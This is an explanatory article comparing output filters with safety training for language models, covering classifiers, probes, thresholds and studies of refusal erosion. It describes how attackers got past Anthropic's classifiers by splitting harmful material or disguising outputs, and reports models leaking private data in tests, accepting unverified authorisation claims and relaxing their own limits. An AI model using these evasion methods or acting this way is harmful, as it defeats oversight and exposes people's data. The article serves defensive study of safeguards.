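# Output filters and safety training: content classifiers, personal-data detection and schema validation for language models

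## What is an output filter, and how does it differ from training a model to behave?

A large language model is a program that writes text by continuing the text it receives. Such models power assistants like ChatGPT and Gemini, as well as help desks, search pages and office software. They sometimes produce harmful or unusable output, such as a stranger's phone number, instructions for a crime, or a malformed command that makes another program fail. Developers have two broad ways to prevent this. Safety training changes the model itself so that it declines certain requests or avoids certain outputs. An output filter checks each output before delivery, without changing the model, and can pass the text, block it, redact part of it or repair it.

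Large developers generally use both. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's models for misuse, calls training the first line of defence and describes separate classifiers on inputs and outputs as standard for frontier models.

### How a model generates text, and what training changes

A language model produces a reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. Given the tokens so far, t₁ to tᵢ₋₁, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, written P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁). The surrounding software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) defines a response as the result of sampling from these distributions in sequence. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the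 probabilities of its tokens. Because the software samples each token, the same question can get a different reply each time.

Pretraining on web text first sets these probabilities. Developers then adjust them by supervised fine-tuning on example answers, by reinforcement learning from human feedback (which rewards the kind of answer human raters prefer), or by direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. All these methods change the weights, the numbers inside the model that determine the probabilities. After safety training, a model asked for a private person's home address is likely to begin a refusal and unlikely to begin an address.

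Researchers can measure this shift at each position in the reply with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. According to *ShallowDefend* (2026), safety training in current models is known to shift the distribution almost only over the first few tokens. That paper's method has the model write an assessment of the request before it answers. With this method, the shift spread over the whole assessment, peaked near the token that settles the decision, and then faded. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains a model's reasoning for safety, reports a divergence that stays high through the reasoning and the final answer on safety prompts and is very low on general ones. How far the shift extends therefore depends on the training method.

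In all these cases, training makes an output less likely but not impossible. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) formalize this in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*. If P is the model before training and P′ the model afterwards, then for a prompt x and a response y, P(y | x) > 0 implies P′(y | x) > 0. A refusal learned this way is a tendency, sometimes a very strong one. An output filter is a separate test that runs on the text the model has produced. It can misjudge the text, but it runs on every reply, however unlikely that reply was.

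### One phone number, six places to stop it

Suppose a retailer runs a customer-service assistant, and a customer asks when her parcel will arrive. The system fetches order records and places them in the model's prompt, but mistakenly includes another customer's record. The model drafts a polite reply saying that the parcel will arrive on Tuesday and that the driver will call beforehand, but the phone number it gives is the other customer's.

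Stripping phone numbers from the training data would not have helped the retailer, because the model got the number from the order database moments before using it. The retailer could also have changed the model's weights through safety training against giving out personal details. But reading a customer's own number back to her is good service, so the training would have to teach the model to distinguish her number from everyone else's.

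Limiting what goes into the prompt is more promising. If the system fetches only the records of the customer who is asking, the model has no other customer's number to copy. A written instruction never to reveal other customers' details is weaker, since it too only changes the probability of a leak. Some systems also screen the incoming request. *NeuroFilter* (2026), a privacy filter for AI agents, does this to stop an attack before the agent uses any computation on a reply. Screening wouldn't help the retailer, because the customer is asking an ordinary question about a delivery rather than attacking the system.

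The software can set the probability of specific tokens to zero during decoding, the step at which it picks each token. Many systems already discard the least likely tokens at this step. Banning digits would block the phone number, but it would also block the order number and the delivery date.

An output filter works at the next stage, the boundary, where the model's output passes to a user, a program or another system. The draft is now text, so the filter can search it for anything shaped like a phone number, compare each match with the customer's own record and the retailer's published numbers, and remove any that appear in neither. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a framework for protecting AI agents, puts its last check at this point. The developer lists what the agent's responses should look like and what they must not contain, and a language model compares the draft with both lists. The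 check can block a bad reply even when an attack has already influenced the agent.

The sixth place is the program that receives the assistant's reply. If that program is a text-messaging service, it can take the phone number from the account database and ignore any number the model wrote.

Assistants have made similar mistakes in public. The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025), an entry in its incident monitor, describes a user who asked Meta's assistant for a train company's contact details and got a private individual's number. Gizmodo (2026), drawing on an article by Eileen Guo in MIT Technology Review, mentions a software developer in Israel who began to receive customer-service calls because Gemini was giving out his number. *El extraño caso del hombre* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) gives the fullest account. In August 2026 a woman sent a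 Spanish engineer a WhatsApp message demanding a refund from an online pharmacy, and then a screenshot in which Gemini Flash gave his number as the pharmacy's. By October he had received at least eight such messages and calls, on subjects including laser treatment, a used mountain bike and a delivery of mangoes. In one case the number came from ChatGPT.

Nobody has established why the models gave out the engineer's number. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* reports two hypotheses. The safety researcher Linda Petrini thinks the number may once have appeared on commercial pages that ended up in the training data. José Hernández-Orallo, of the Polytechnic University of Valencia, suggests that the models may have made it up, since they do not generate digits perfectly at random and some combinations can recur. Cleaning the training data would help only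 if Petrini is right, while an output filter could detect the number under either hypothesis. However, the filter would need a reliable directory to establish that the number was not the pharmacy's.

### Reading the evidence and enforcing the decision

Discussions of filters often confuse what a safeguard examines with where it intervenes. A safeguard can examine text, either the user's prompt or the model's draft, or it can examine the model's activations, the internal values the model computes on the way to each token. A small classifier that reads these values is called an activation probe. Where a safeguard gets its evidence does not determine where the system acts on it, so a probe is not necessarily an internal safeguard like training just because it reads the model's activations.

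*GUARD-SLM* (2026), a probe-based defence for small language models, runs the user's prompt through the model once and gives a classifier the last token's activation at one chosen layer. If the classifier labels the prompt malicious, the system returns a refusal and generates nothing. OutGuard, the method in *Safe responses matter* (2026), also uses activations, but it judges the generated output. It trains one classifier for each layer of the model, keeps those that perform well enough, and releases the text only if more than half of them classify the output as safe. OutGuard is an output filter by the definition used here because it decides whether to release generated text, even though it relies on the model's internal activations. *GUARD-SLM* is not, because it judges the prompt.

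According to *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), activation monitors are in many cases harder to bypass than filters that read only text, because they are tied to the model's own computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* also presents them as a way to avoid the significant delay and computing cost that text-based monitors can add. But activation monitors need access to the model's internals. A company that rents a model over the internet usually receives only text, so it can filter only text.

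### Three kinds of filter, four actions

A content classifier is a trained model that scores how likely a text is to belong to a forbidden category, such as violent threats or encouragement of self-harm. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), a survey of open safety tools, lists Llama Guard, a family of language models that Meta fine-tuned for this purpose and that can judge both prompts and responses. In the retailer's system, a content classifier would catch an abusive reply but might well let the parcel message through, since it is polite throughout.

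A personal-data detector searches for particular items, usually without assessing tone or topic. Presidio, another tool in the survey, identifies and anonymises items such as names, locations and credit card numbers. These detectors use patterns to find strings with a regular format, such as phone numbers, and trained models to find items without one, such as names.

Schema validation applies when the output goes to a program. Suppose the retailer's assistant can also issue refunds by filling in a form with an order number, an amount and a currency. A validator checks that every field is present, that the amount is a number and that the currency is one the shop accepts. François and colleagues include Instructor, a Python library for getting such structured output from language models. They warn that a program which processes this output without cleaning it first may be open to injection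 attacks, so even a well-formed refund request may be unsafe.

After checking an output, a filter can pass it unchanged, block it, redact part of it, or repair it. If the filter blocks the output, the user typically sees a standard refusal. Redacting the parcel message would replace the phone number with a blank and leave the delivery date in place. To repair an output, the filter can correct it directly or have the model try again. Retrying works well for a missing field in a refund form, but less well for the parcel message, because the wrong record is still in the prompt and the model may copy the same number again. Blocking the message would protect the other customer just as well as redaction, but the first customer wouldn't learn when her parcel is coming.

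### Counting a filter's errors

A classifier normally produces a score, and the system acts when the score is above a threshold the developer picks. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) gives real counts for a threshold of 0.50. The study put a harmfulness scorer called Jev in front of a language model and tested it on XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. Jev filtered inputs, but the arithmetic is the same for outputs.

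| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts | 181 | 19 | 200 |
| Safe prompts | 24 | 226 | 250 |
| Total | 205 | 245 | 450 |

Recall, the share of unsafe items that the filter flags, is 90.5% (181 of 200). Precision, the share of flagged items that are unsafe, is 88.3% (181 of 205). The false positive rate, the share of safe items that the filter flags, is 9.6% (24 of 250). This rate would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, since XSTest's safe prompts were included because they resemble dangerous ones. Precision depends on the mix of items as well as on the filter, and falls when unsafe items are rare.

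Raising the threshold blocks fewer harmless items but lets more harmful ones through. The same study also tried a set-up that eases this trade-off. It blocked prompts with high scores immediately, but sent prompts with scores in a middle range to the model and then used Jev to check the response.

In these counts, the filter's refusals add to those from the model's own training. With no filter, the model answered 178 of the 200 unsafe prompts. With the filter, 19 of them reached the model, and it answered 15. Refusals of safe prompts rose from 3 to 27, and 24 of the 27 came from the filter.

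### The claim and the objection

The argument for output filters is that they enforce a constraint such as "no other customer's phone number leaves this system" better than training alone, because a separate component can test the actual text, while training only makes a leak less likely. François and colleagues similarly report a growing recognition that safety is at least as much a property of the whole system as of the model.

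The opposing view is that no filter outside the model can be sufficient, because a filter with limited computing power will let through some of the harmful text the model can still write. Dutt and colleagues defend a version of this view and conclude that preventing such text may require changing what the model can represent or how it reasons.

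## Why is training alone not enough?

There are four arguments for adding a filter to a trained model: the model still fails in rare cases, permissions differ between users, rules change, and later training can weaken refusals. Each argument holds only in some settings.

### Rare failures and many requests

Dutt and colleagues use the term support-preserving for training that leaves every possible response possible. The usual methods fit this description because they multiply probabilities and do not delete outcomes. A simple case is exponential tilting:

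P′(y | x) ∝ P(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y))

Here r(x, y) is the reward for giving response y to prompt x, and β sets how much the reward counts. An exponential is never zero, so a bad reward can reduce a response's probability but not to zero. Their theorem extends this to H, the set of all harmful responses to a prompt. Let g(y) be the factor by which training multiplied the probability of y. The probability of H after training is then the sum of g(y) · P(y | x) over the responses in H. If H had a positive probability before training and g is positive throughout H, the sum is also positive.

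Suppose that before safety training, a model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt 2% of the time, and training multiplies the weight of every harmful answer by e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.000045, relative to the harmless ones. The chance of a harmful answer falls to 0.02 × 0.000045 ÷ 0.98, a little under one in a million. A tester who sends the prompt ten thousand times will almost certainly see no failure. But the chance of at least one failure in n independent requests, each with failure probability p, is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 60% for a million requests and 99% for five million. A filter that caught 95% of the failures would cut the expected number in five million requests from 4.6 to 0.23, provided that its misses were unrelated to the model's.

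The theorem is sound, but it sets no lower limit on the probability that remains. A language model gives some tiny probability to almost any string, including nonsense, so an output can remain possible without anyone ever seeing it. Dutt and colleagues also exclude methods that set probabilities to exactly zero. Decoding software does this when it discards the least likely tokens, so a deployed system may be unable to produce some outputs that its model could. But it discards tokens because they are unlikely, not because they are harmful, so it gives no protection once a prompt has made the harmful continuation likely. Attackers look for such prompts, and a prompt that has worked once will often work again, contrary to the assumption that requests are independent.

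The argument therefore depends on measured failure rates, which are far above one in a million for openly harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with its model Claude Fable 5.1, gives results for harmful prompts in seven languages, with the production classifiers switched off. The model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of them, failing on about 53 per thousand. Anthropic graded strictly, and many of the responses it counted as failures discouraged the harmful behaviour but gave too much procedural detail. On Anthropic's website, where a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) adds safety guidance, the model responded harmlessly to 99.53%, failing on about 5 per thousand. The added guidance therefore removed roughly nine-tenths of the failures without retraining or filtering.

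### Who is asking

Whether the retailer's assistant may give out a phone number depends on which customer is asking. The model's weights are the same for every customer, but an access rule can look up the customer's account.

Anthropic applies the same principle to hazardous knowledge by offering one set of weights in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for individuals and organisations Anthropic has vetted. A biologist's verified status therefore changes what she can obtain from the same model.

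Training can teach a model to respond differently depending on a user's status. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained this model to refuse more when a user has been flagged as potentially high risk, and to apply stricter limits for users known or predicted to be under 18. The weights can encode a rule such as "decline this for a minor", but not which users are minors, so that information has to come from account records or a separate predictor. Even with that information, the model is highly likely, but not certain, to follow the rule.

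When the only evidence for a claim is the user's word, the model has to judge whether to believe it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than its earlier model Claude Opus 5. The result of a database lookup doesn't depend on how persuasive the user is, but a lookup only helps when permission is recorded, as with access to a phone number or a medical file. It can't establish why someone wants to know how a toxin works.

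### Changing the rules

Companies revise their policies more often than they retrain large models. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, describe the appeal of a separate filter that the developer can update while the model that writes the text stays broadly capable. In the simplest case, a retailer that decides to stop giving out drivers' phone numbers can add one line to an access rule and apply it the same afternoon.

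A content classifier takes more work. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model generates examples of each kind, and the researchers train classifiers on them. To cover a new danger, they edit the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers. They did this when they moved from a system covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to one covering only chemical weapons. The main model does not change.

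A separate filter is also easier to test. A developer can run the same stored conversations through the old and new versions and read every case where the results differ. Developers test models in a similar way, and OpenAI checks new models against jailbreaks (prompting strategies that defeat a model's safeguards) from earlier rounds of testing. But retraining a model to fix one failure may alter its behaviour on unrelated requests.

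Classifiers are harder to audit than access rules. Anyone can read an access rule and work out what it will do, but only testing can establish whether a classifier blocks what its constitution says it should. The surrounding software matters too. During an early trial of the system, Sharma and colleagues received a report that looked like a complete defeat of the classifiers. The cause was a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the text.

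### How later training weakens refusals

Companies often fine-tune a general model on their own data to make it better at a particular job. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, measured how this affects refusals when the new data contain nothing harmful. They fine-tuned eight chat models on five ordinary datasets: three of instructions with answers (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca), one of mathematics questions (GSM8K) and one of medical questions (MedQA). Most runs lasted 200 steps on 1,600 examples and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. For two of the models, the researchers also ran fine-tuning that updated all the weights, using the three instruction datasets. With three random seeds for each combination, this produced 138 fine-tuned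 models. Each one responded to 288 harmful requests, and another language model judged whether it had complied.

Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 model versions. The table gives results for some of the models, and its last column covers only the versions with an increase that large.

| Model and method | Versions weakened | Harmful compliance before | Harmful compliance after |
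|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 9 of 15 | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 9 of 9 | 0.7% | 53.5–84.4% |
| Ministral-8B, LoRA | 9 of 15 | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B, LoRA | 4 of 15 | 7.3% | 18.1–23.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, LoRA | 9 of 15 | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% |

How much fine-tuning weakened refusals depended heavily on the data. In the main set of seven models, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA runs, Dolly in 18 and Code-Alpaca in 15. The mathematics and medical questions mostly left refusals intact, although the mathematics set, GSM8K, raised harmful compliance in one model, OLMo-2-13B, by 23 to 35 points. Runs that differed only in their random seed gave results up to 26 points apart. A company therefore can't tell from the dataset alone whether its fine-tuned model will still refuse.

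*RefusalGuard* (2026), however, reports substantial damage to safety after LoRA training on the GSM8K mathematics data, even in Llama-3.1-8B, whose refusals survived the same dataset in Cao and colleagues' experiment. The two studies used different set-ups, so neither shows how GSM8K affects safety in general. *RefusalGuard* also presents a fine-tuning method that preserves much more of the model's safety, which suggests that better training can prevent part of the erosion. Screening the new data for harmful content is less promising, because harmless answers can also weaken refusals. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) examines how this happens when the answers are paired with benign requests that the model would at first decline.

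Cao and colleagues also fitted probes to the internal activations of each original model, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and applied these probes unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes still classified at least 97.7% of requests correctly in every version, even in those that complied with most harmful requests. But a few tokens later, where the model is about to begin its answer, the probes missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) likewise argues that benign fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the output that produces refusals, and that this explains why alignment is both fragile and recoverable.

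These results favour an additional safeguard for companies that host models and let customers fine-tune them. Fine-tuning does not change the weights of a separate text classifier, and a probe that reads the end of the request should keep working afterwards, though one placed just before the answer may not. These safeguards can't be relied on for downloaded models, because whoever fine-tunes the model also decides whether to run a filter.

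### What classifiers added to a trained model

The best-known comparison of a trained model with and without classifiers is in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of research by Sharma and colleagues. It reports a test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which already had extensive safety training.

The jailbreak attempts succeeded 86% of the time with training alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers added. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 of the 5,000 sampled conversations), which was not statistically significant. They also increased computation by 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues note that the rise in wrongful refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, the subject the classifiers covered.

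The 86% comes from a test that the researchers built from known attack techniques, keeping only prompts that worked on a version of the model with no safety training. The trained refusals of a 2024 model therefore did little against determined attackers, but the figure is not the rate at which Claude answered harmful requests from the public.

The improvement also can't be attributed to output filtering alone, because the system had one classifier on inputs and another on outputs. Sharma and colleagues measured their separate effects on a sample of prompts from an earlier trial, in which they had paid outsiders to attack the system. About 16% of these prompts succeeded against a model without safety training, and about 14% against the trained model. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The input classifier therefore accounted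 for most of the improvement on these prompts, and the output classifier stopped three-quarters of the attacks that still succeeded. These shares depend on the order in which the classifiers were added, since an output classifier added first might have stopped many of the same attacks. The two classifiers also depend on each other, because the researchers trained the input classifier to block prompts designed to disguise the model's output.

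That earlier trial had 183 active participants, who spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that works on nearly all questions in a field. But the prototype they tested refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's website, far too much for a working product.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened an improved version to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. It estimated that the 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on the task. Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants then did, one with a universal jailbreak and another with one that Anthropic considered borderline. Participants could see from an automatic grader when an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker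 could not. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout, whereas in normal operation it could have updated them once an attack appeared. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to the system.

Newer models have much better training, so the gap may now be smaller, but developers seldom publish results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's resistance to jailbreaks without the production safeguards and noted that this measures only one layer of protection. Anthropic's 2026 card comes closer to a full comparison for cybersecurity. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 built working attacks on known flaws in the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 trials. With Fable 5.1's safeguards on, the classifiers fired consistently across all the cybersecurity tests, and the system passed the flagged requests to an older model,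 Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 offers no advantage over Opus 4.8 on such tasks. However, the tests did not disguise their requests, and the safeguards combine an activation probe with a classifier that judges the conversation, so these results also reflect more than output filtering.

Based on retrospective testing, OpenAI believes that its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which was connected with its models' attempts at difficult hacking exercises. This is OpenAI's own assessment, and it covers the safeguards as a whole.

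### What training does better

A filter that receives only the finished reply must classify it without the conversation that led to it. The model has that whole conversation, along with any instructions and documents in its prompt. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the danger, and reports significant gains over earlier models. But a model may still use the context badly. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in a long conversation.

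A trained model can also give a better reply than a filter can, because it can leave out the dangerous detail and answer the rest. An output filter that detects a problem halfway through an answer can stop the text or remove part of it, but it would have to call a language model again to write a safe and useful alternative.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, built this into the training of OpenAI's GPT-5. Earlier OpenAI models had learned either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. This led them to help too much in some cases and too little in others. For example, o3 fully answered a neutrally worded request for technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material, but flatly refused when a more suspicious prompt asked for the same details.

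Safe-completion training judges the response instead. In the reinforcement-learning stage, one score s, from 0 to 1, measures how well the response keeps to the safety policy, and another score h, also from 0 to 1, measures how helpful it is. The reward is their product:

r = h · s

With invented scores for a question about a dangerous chemical, a complete recipe might get a helpfulness score of h = 0.9 and a safety score of s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. General safety information with a pointer to legitimate sources might score h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model towards the partial answer. A well-explained refusal also earns some credit for helpfulness, since for some requests it is the best response available.

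The researchers compared two models meant to differ only in this part of their training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four responses to each. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe responses more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts (those with both legitimate and harmful uses) and by 10 points on malicious ones. In the controlled pair, safety improved on dual-use prompts and stayed about the same on other prompts, while helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale.

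The remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models also differ in many other ways, so this comparison does not show that the new training caused the whole improvement.

Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared responses to 2,000 prompts chosen because they touch on illicit behaviour. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%, a large gain that a filter could hardly match. But they still considered about one in ten of the new model's responses unsafe.

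Training has improved further since then. In OpenAI's simulated office tasks, which are designed to tempt a model into mistakes, GPT-5.6 Sol caused some unintended harm in 18.8% of cases and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in 3.4%. The rate of data exfiltration, in which private information leaves the system, fell from 14.1% to 4.3%. OpenAI then added written instructions about when to ask the user for approval. These cut Sol's exfiltration rate to 8.8%, but Astra's stayed about the same, at 4.5%. Results like these help explain why OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment the "primary lever" against misaligned behaviour and monitoring an additional layer. Even so, a leak rate above 4% in difficult cases is too high for a company that handles personal records.

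Finally, trained behaviour is part of the weights, so it is included when a developer releases a model for download. The developer can also recommend a filter but cannot make anyone run it. Anyone who downloads Llama-3.1-8B gets its refusals, but could weaken them by repeating the 200 training steps that Cao and colleagues used.

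## How does a content classifier check a response?

Anthropic trained its 2025 classifiers on examples based on a written policy. The classifiers score any text they are given, and the system stops a reply if the score crosses a threshold. Anthropic has since redesigned the system because attackers found weaknesses in it and because running a second language model over every conversation takes a lot of computing power.

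### From a policy to a score

Sharma and colleagues wrote their policy as two lists. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The harmless list includes naming common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. Without the harmless list, a classifier might learn to block chemistry in general. A much longer harmless list helped lower the prototype's high refusal rate.

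A language model without safety training then writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless responses to them. Another model removes any refusals. To add variety, the researchers translate and paraphrase the examples, rewrite them in the style of known attacks, and have a language model write new attacks. They also add harmless material from contractors.

The classifier starts as a general-purpose language model. To check prompts, the researchers fine-tune it to produce a verdict as its next token. To check responses, they add a small output layer that gives a score between 0 and 1 after every token, so the system can stop a reply partway through. Their classifiers generally improved with larger models, more training data and more kinds of rewriting. But the labels come from the policy and the model that wrote the examples, so vague policy wording can cause classifier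 errors.

### Where the threshold comes from

A classifier gives each response a score, such as 0.7, and someone must choose the threshold for refusing it. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds using WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of them. With a sample of 100,000 conversations, this means ranking them by score and putting the threshold just below the hundredth-highest score. The method assumes that almost all ordinary conversations are harmless, so the threshold fixes the rate of wrongful refusals. Recall is then whatever the classifier achieves at that threshold.

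*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes another way to choose a threshold, used for prompts about cyberattacks. Google's researchers chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error. They gave the most weight to the rate of false alarms on ordinary prompts (50), followed by the rate of missed attacks (5) and the rate of false alarms on legitimate security questions (2).

A classifier may flag a very different share of harmless traffic when that traffic is unlike the sample used to set its threshold. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe a monitor that the company Reflection AI built for its model Beam. They set the threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. The monitor then flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source, but about 19% of harmless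 sessions supplied by the security-testing company Gray Swan. The Gray Swan sample was small, so its standard error was nearly 9 percentage points, but the gap is still large.

### Judging a response beside its prompt

The reply "Yes, twice that amount should be enough" is harmless after a question about flour and dangerous after a question about poisoning someone. A classifier that receives only the reply must give it the same score in both cases.

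Anthropic's 2025 system used separate input and output classifiers, and Cunningham and colleagues found two kinds of attack that exploited this separation. In one, the attacker splits harmful material into pieces that look harmless on their own. In the other, the model disguises its answer so that it may make sense only to someone who has the prompt.

Such disguises also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one of these attacks and to 49% under another. The researchers did not find this very reassuring, because the drop varied so much that other attacks might harm the answers less.

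Their solution was an exchange classifier, which judges a response together with the prompt that led to it. It first scores the prompt alone. As the model writes, it scores the response in batches of tokens, with the prompt as context. Caching avoids reprocessing the prompt for every batch. The researchers did not need to train a new classifier, because their existing input classifier worked well when given the whole exchange. But it was larger than the old output classifier, and using it on responses increased the compute needed for the safeguards by 50%.

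### Reading the model's activations

An activation probe avoids most of that cost by using values the main model has already computed. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which calculates the probability of harm at token t as:

pₜ = σ(w · ψₜ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here ψₜ is the list of activations at that token, w is a list of learned weights, one for each activation, and b is a learned constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, then adds the results and b to get a number z, called a logit. The sigmoid function σ converts z to a value between 0 and 1. A logit of −3 becomes about 0.05, a logit of 0 becomes 0.5, and a logit of 2 becomes about 0.88.

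Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the reduction in computation with a model of 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, the dimensions they give for Gemma 3 27B. A probe that reads every layer needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, or 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. A separate language model needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so even a small one with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, about 20,000 times as many as the probe.

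Running a probe adds computation, and the system also has to wait for each score before it releases the text. Alfano and colleagues measured the effect with a probe of about 350,000 parameters on a model running on four GPUs and serving 64 simultaneous users. When the probe shared one of those GPUs, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth GPU reduced the loss of output to 0.6%.

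Probes are also fairly accurate. In 2025, Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model. The later probe by Cunningham and colleagues, which read all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4, did better. It missed about 1.4% of attacks in a test on some 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. It almost matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and beat one about a third of that size, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

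A probe's weights are fitted to the activations of one model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) examines whether a probe stays valid after routine changes such as fine-tuning or quantization, which stores the model's weights at lower precision. Developers can't assume it does, so they have to retest the probe after each update.

### Scoring unfinished text

A classifier that can stop a reply partway through has to judge unfinished text, but each training example has one label for the whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same paragraph about laboratory safety, then one gives instructions for making a poison and the other gives advice on ventilation. The first exchange is labelled "harmful" and the second "harmless", so ordinary training pushes the classifier towards a score of 0.5 throughout the shared paragraph, although nothing in it is harmful.

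Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the training of their probe. To reduce false alarms, they averaged its logits over a sliding window of M tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M

The best window was about 16 tokens. If one token has a logit of 12 and the other 15 have logits of −3, the average is about −2.1, and the probability of harm is 0.11. Without averaging, that one token would have stopped the reply. Sixteen consecutive tokens with logits of 2 would still average 2. In use, the probe takes an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens more weight and needs to store only one number between tokens.

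The other change addresses the labels. Training normally minimises a penalty, or loss, that treats every position in the text equally. Cunningham and colleagues instead give more weight to the positions with the highest scores:

L = Σₜ wₜ · ℓ(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. The penalty ℓ is −ln p when y is 1 and −ln(1 − p) when y is 0, where p is the predicted probability of harm. The temperature τ, set to 1 here, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on high scores.

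In a harmful exchange with two positions, the probe might score a harmless opening at −3 and a dangerous passage at 2. The penalties are then 3.05 and 0.13. With equal weights, the average loss is 1.59, almost all of it from the opening, which the probe scored correctly. Softmax weighting gives the opening less than 1% of the weight, and the loss falls to 0.15. In a harmless exchange with the same two scores, the 2 would be a false alarm. Softmax weighting would give it more than 99% of the weight and raise the loss from 1.09 to 2.11. The softmax-weighted loss therefore penalizes the probe only slightly for scoring a harmless opening low in a harmful exchange, but heavily for a confident false alarm.

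The method resembles the one in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), but that one gives a single score to a whole text. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, smoothing and weighting each reduced successful attacks, and using both worked best.

Long texts are harder to classify. Google's researchers trained probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. A linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of the long attacks, because the harmless tokens outweighed the harmful ones in the average. A probe that took the highest value of a moving average missed 1.7%, but it flagged 13.6% of ordinary long prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The researchers chose a more complex probe that computes weighted averages within ten-token windows and takes the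 highest. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of ordinary long prompts. These probes classified prompts, but a linear probe on responses could have the same difficulty in a long session.

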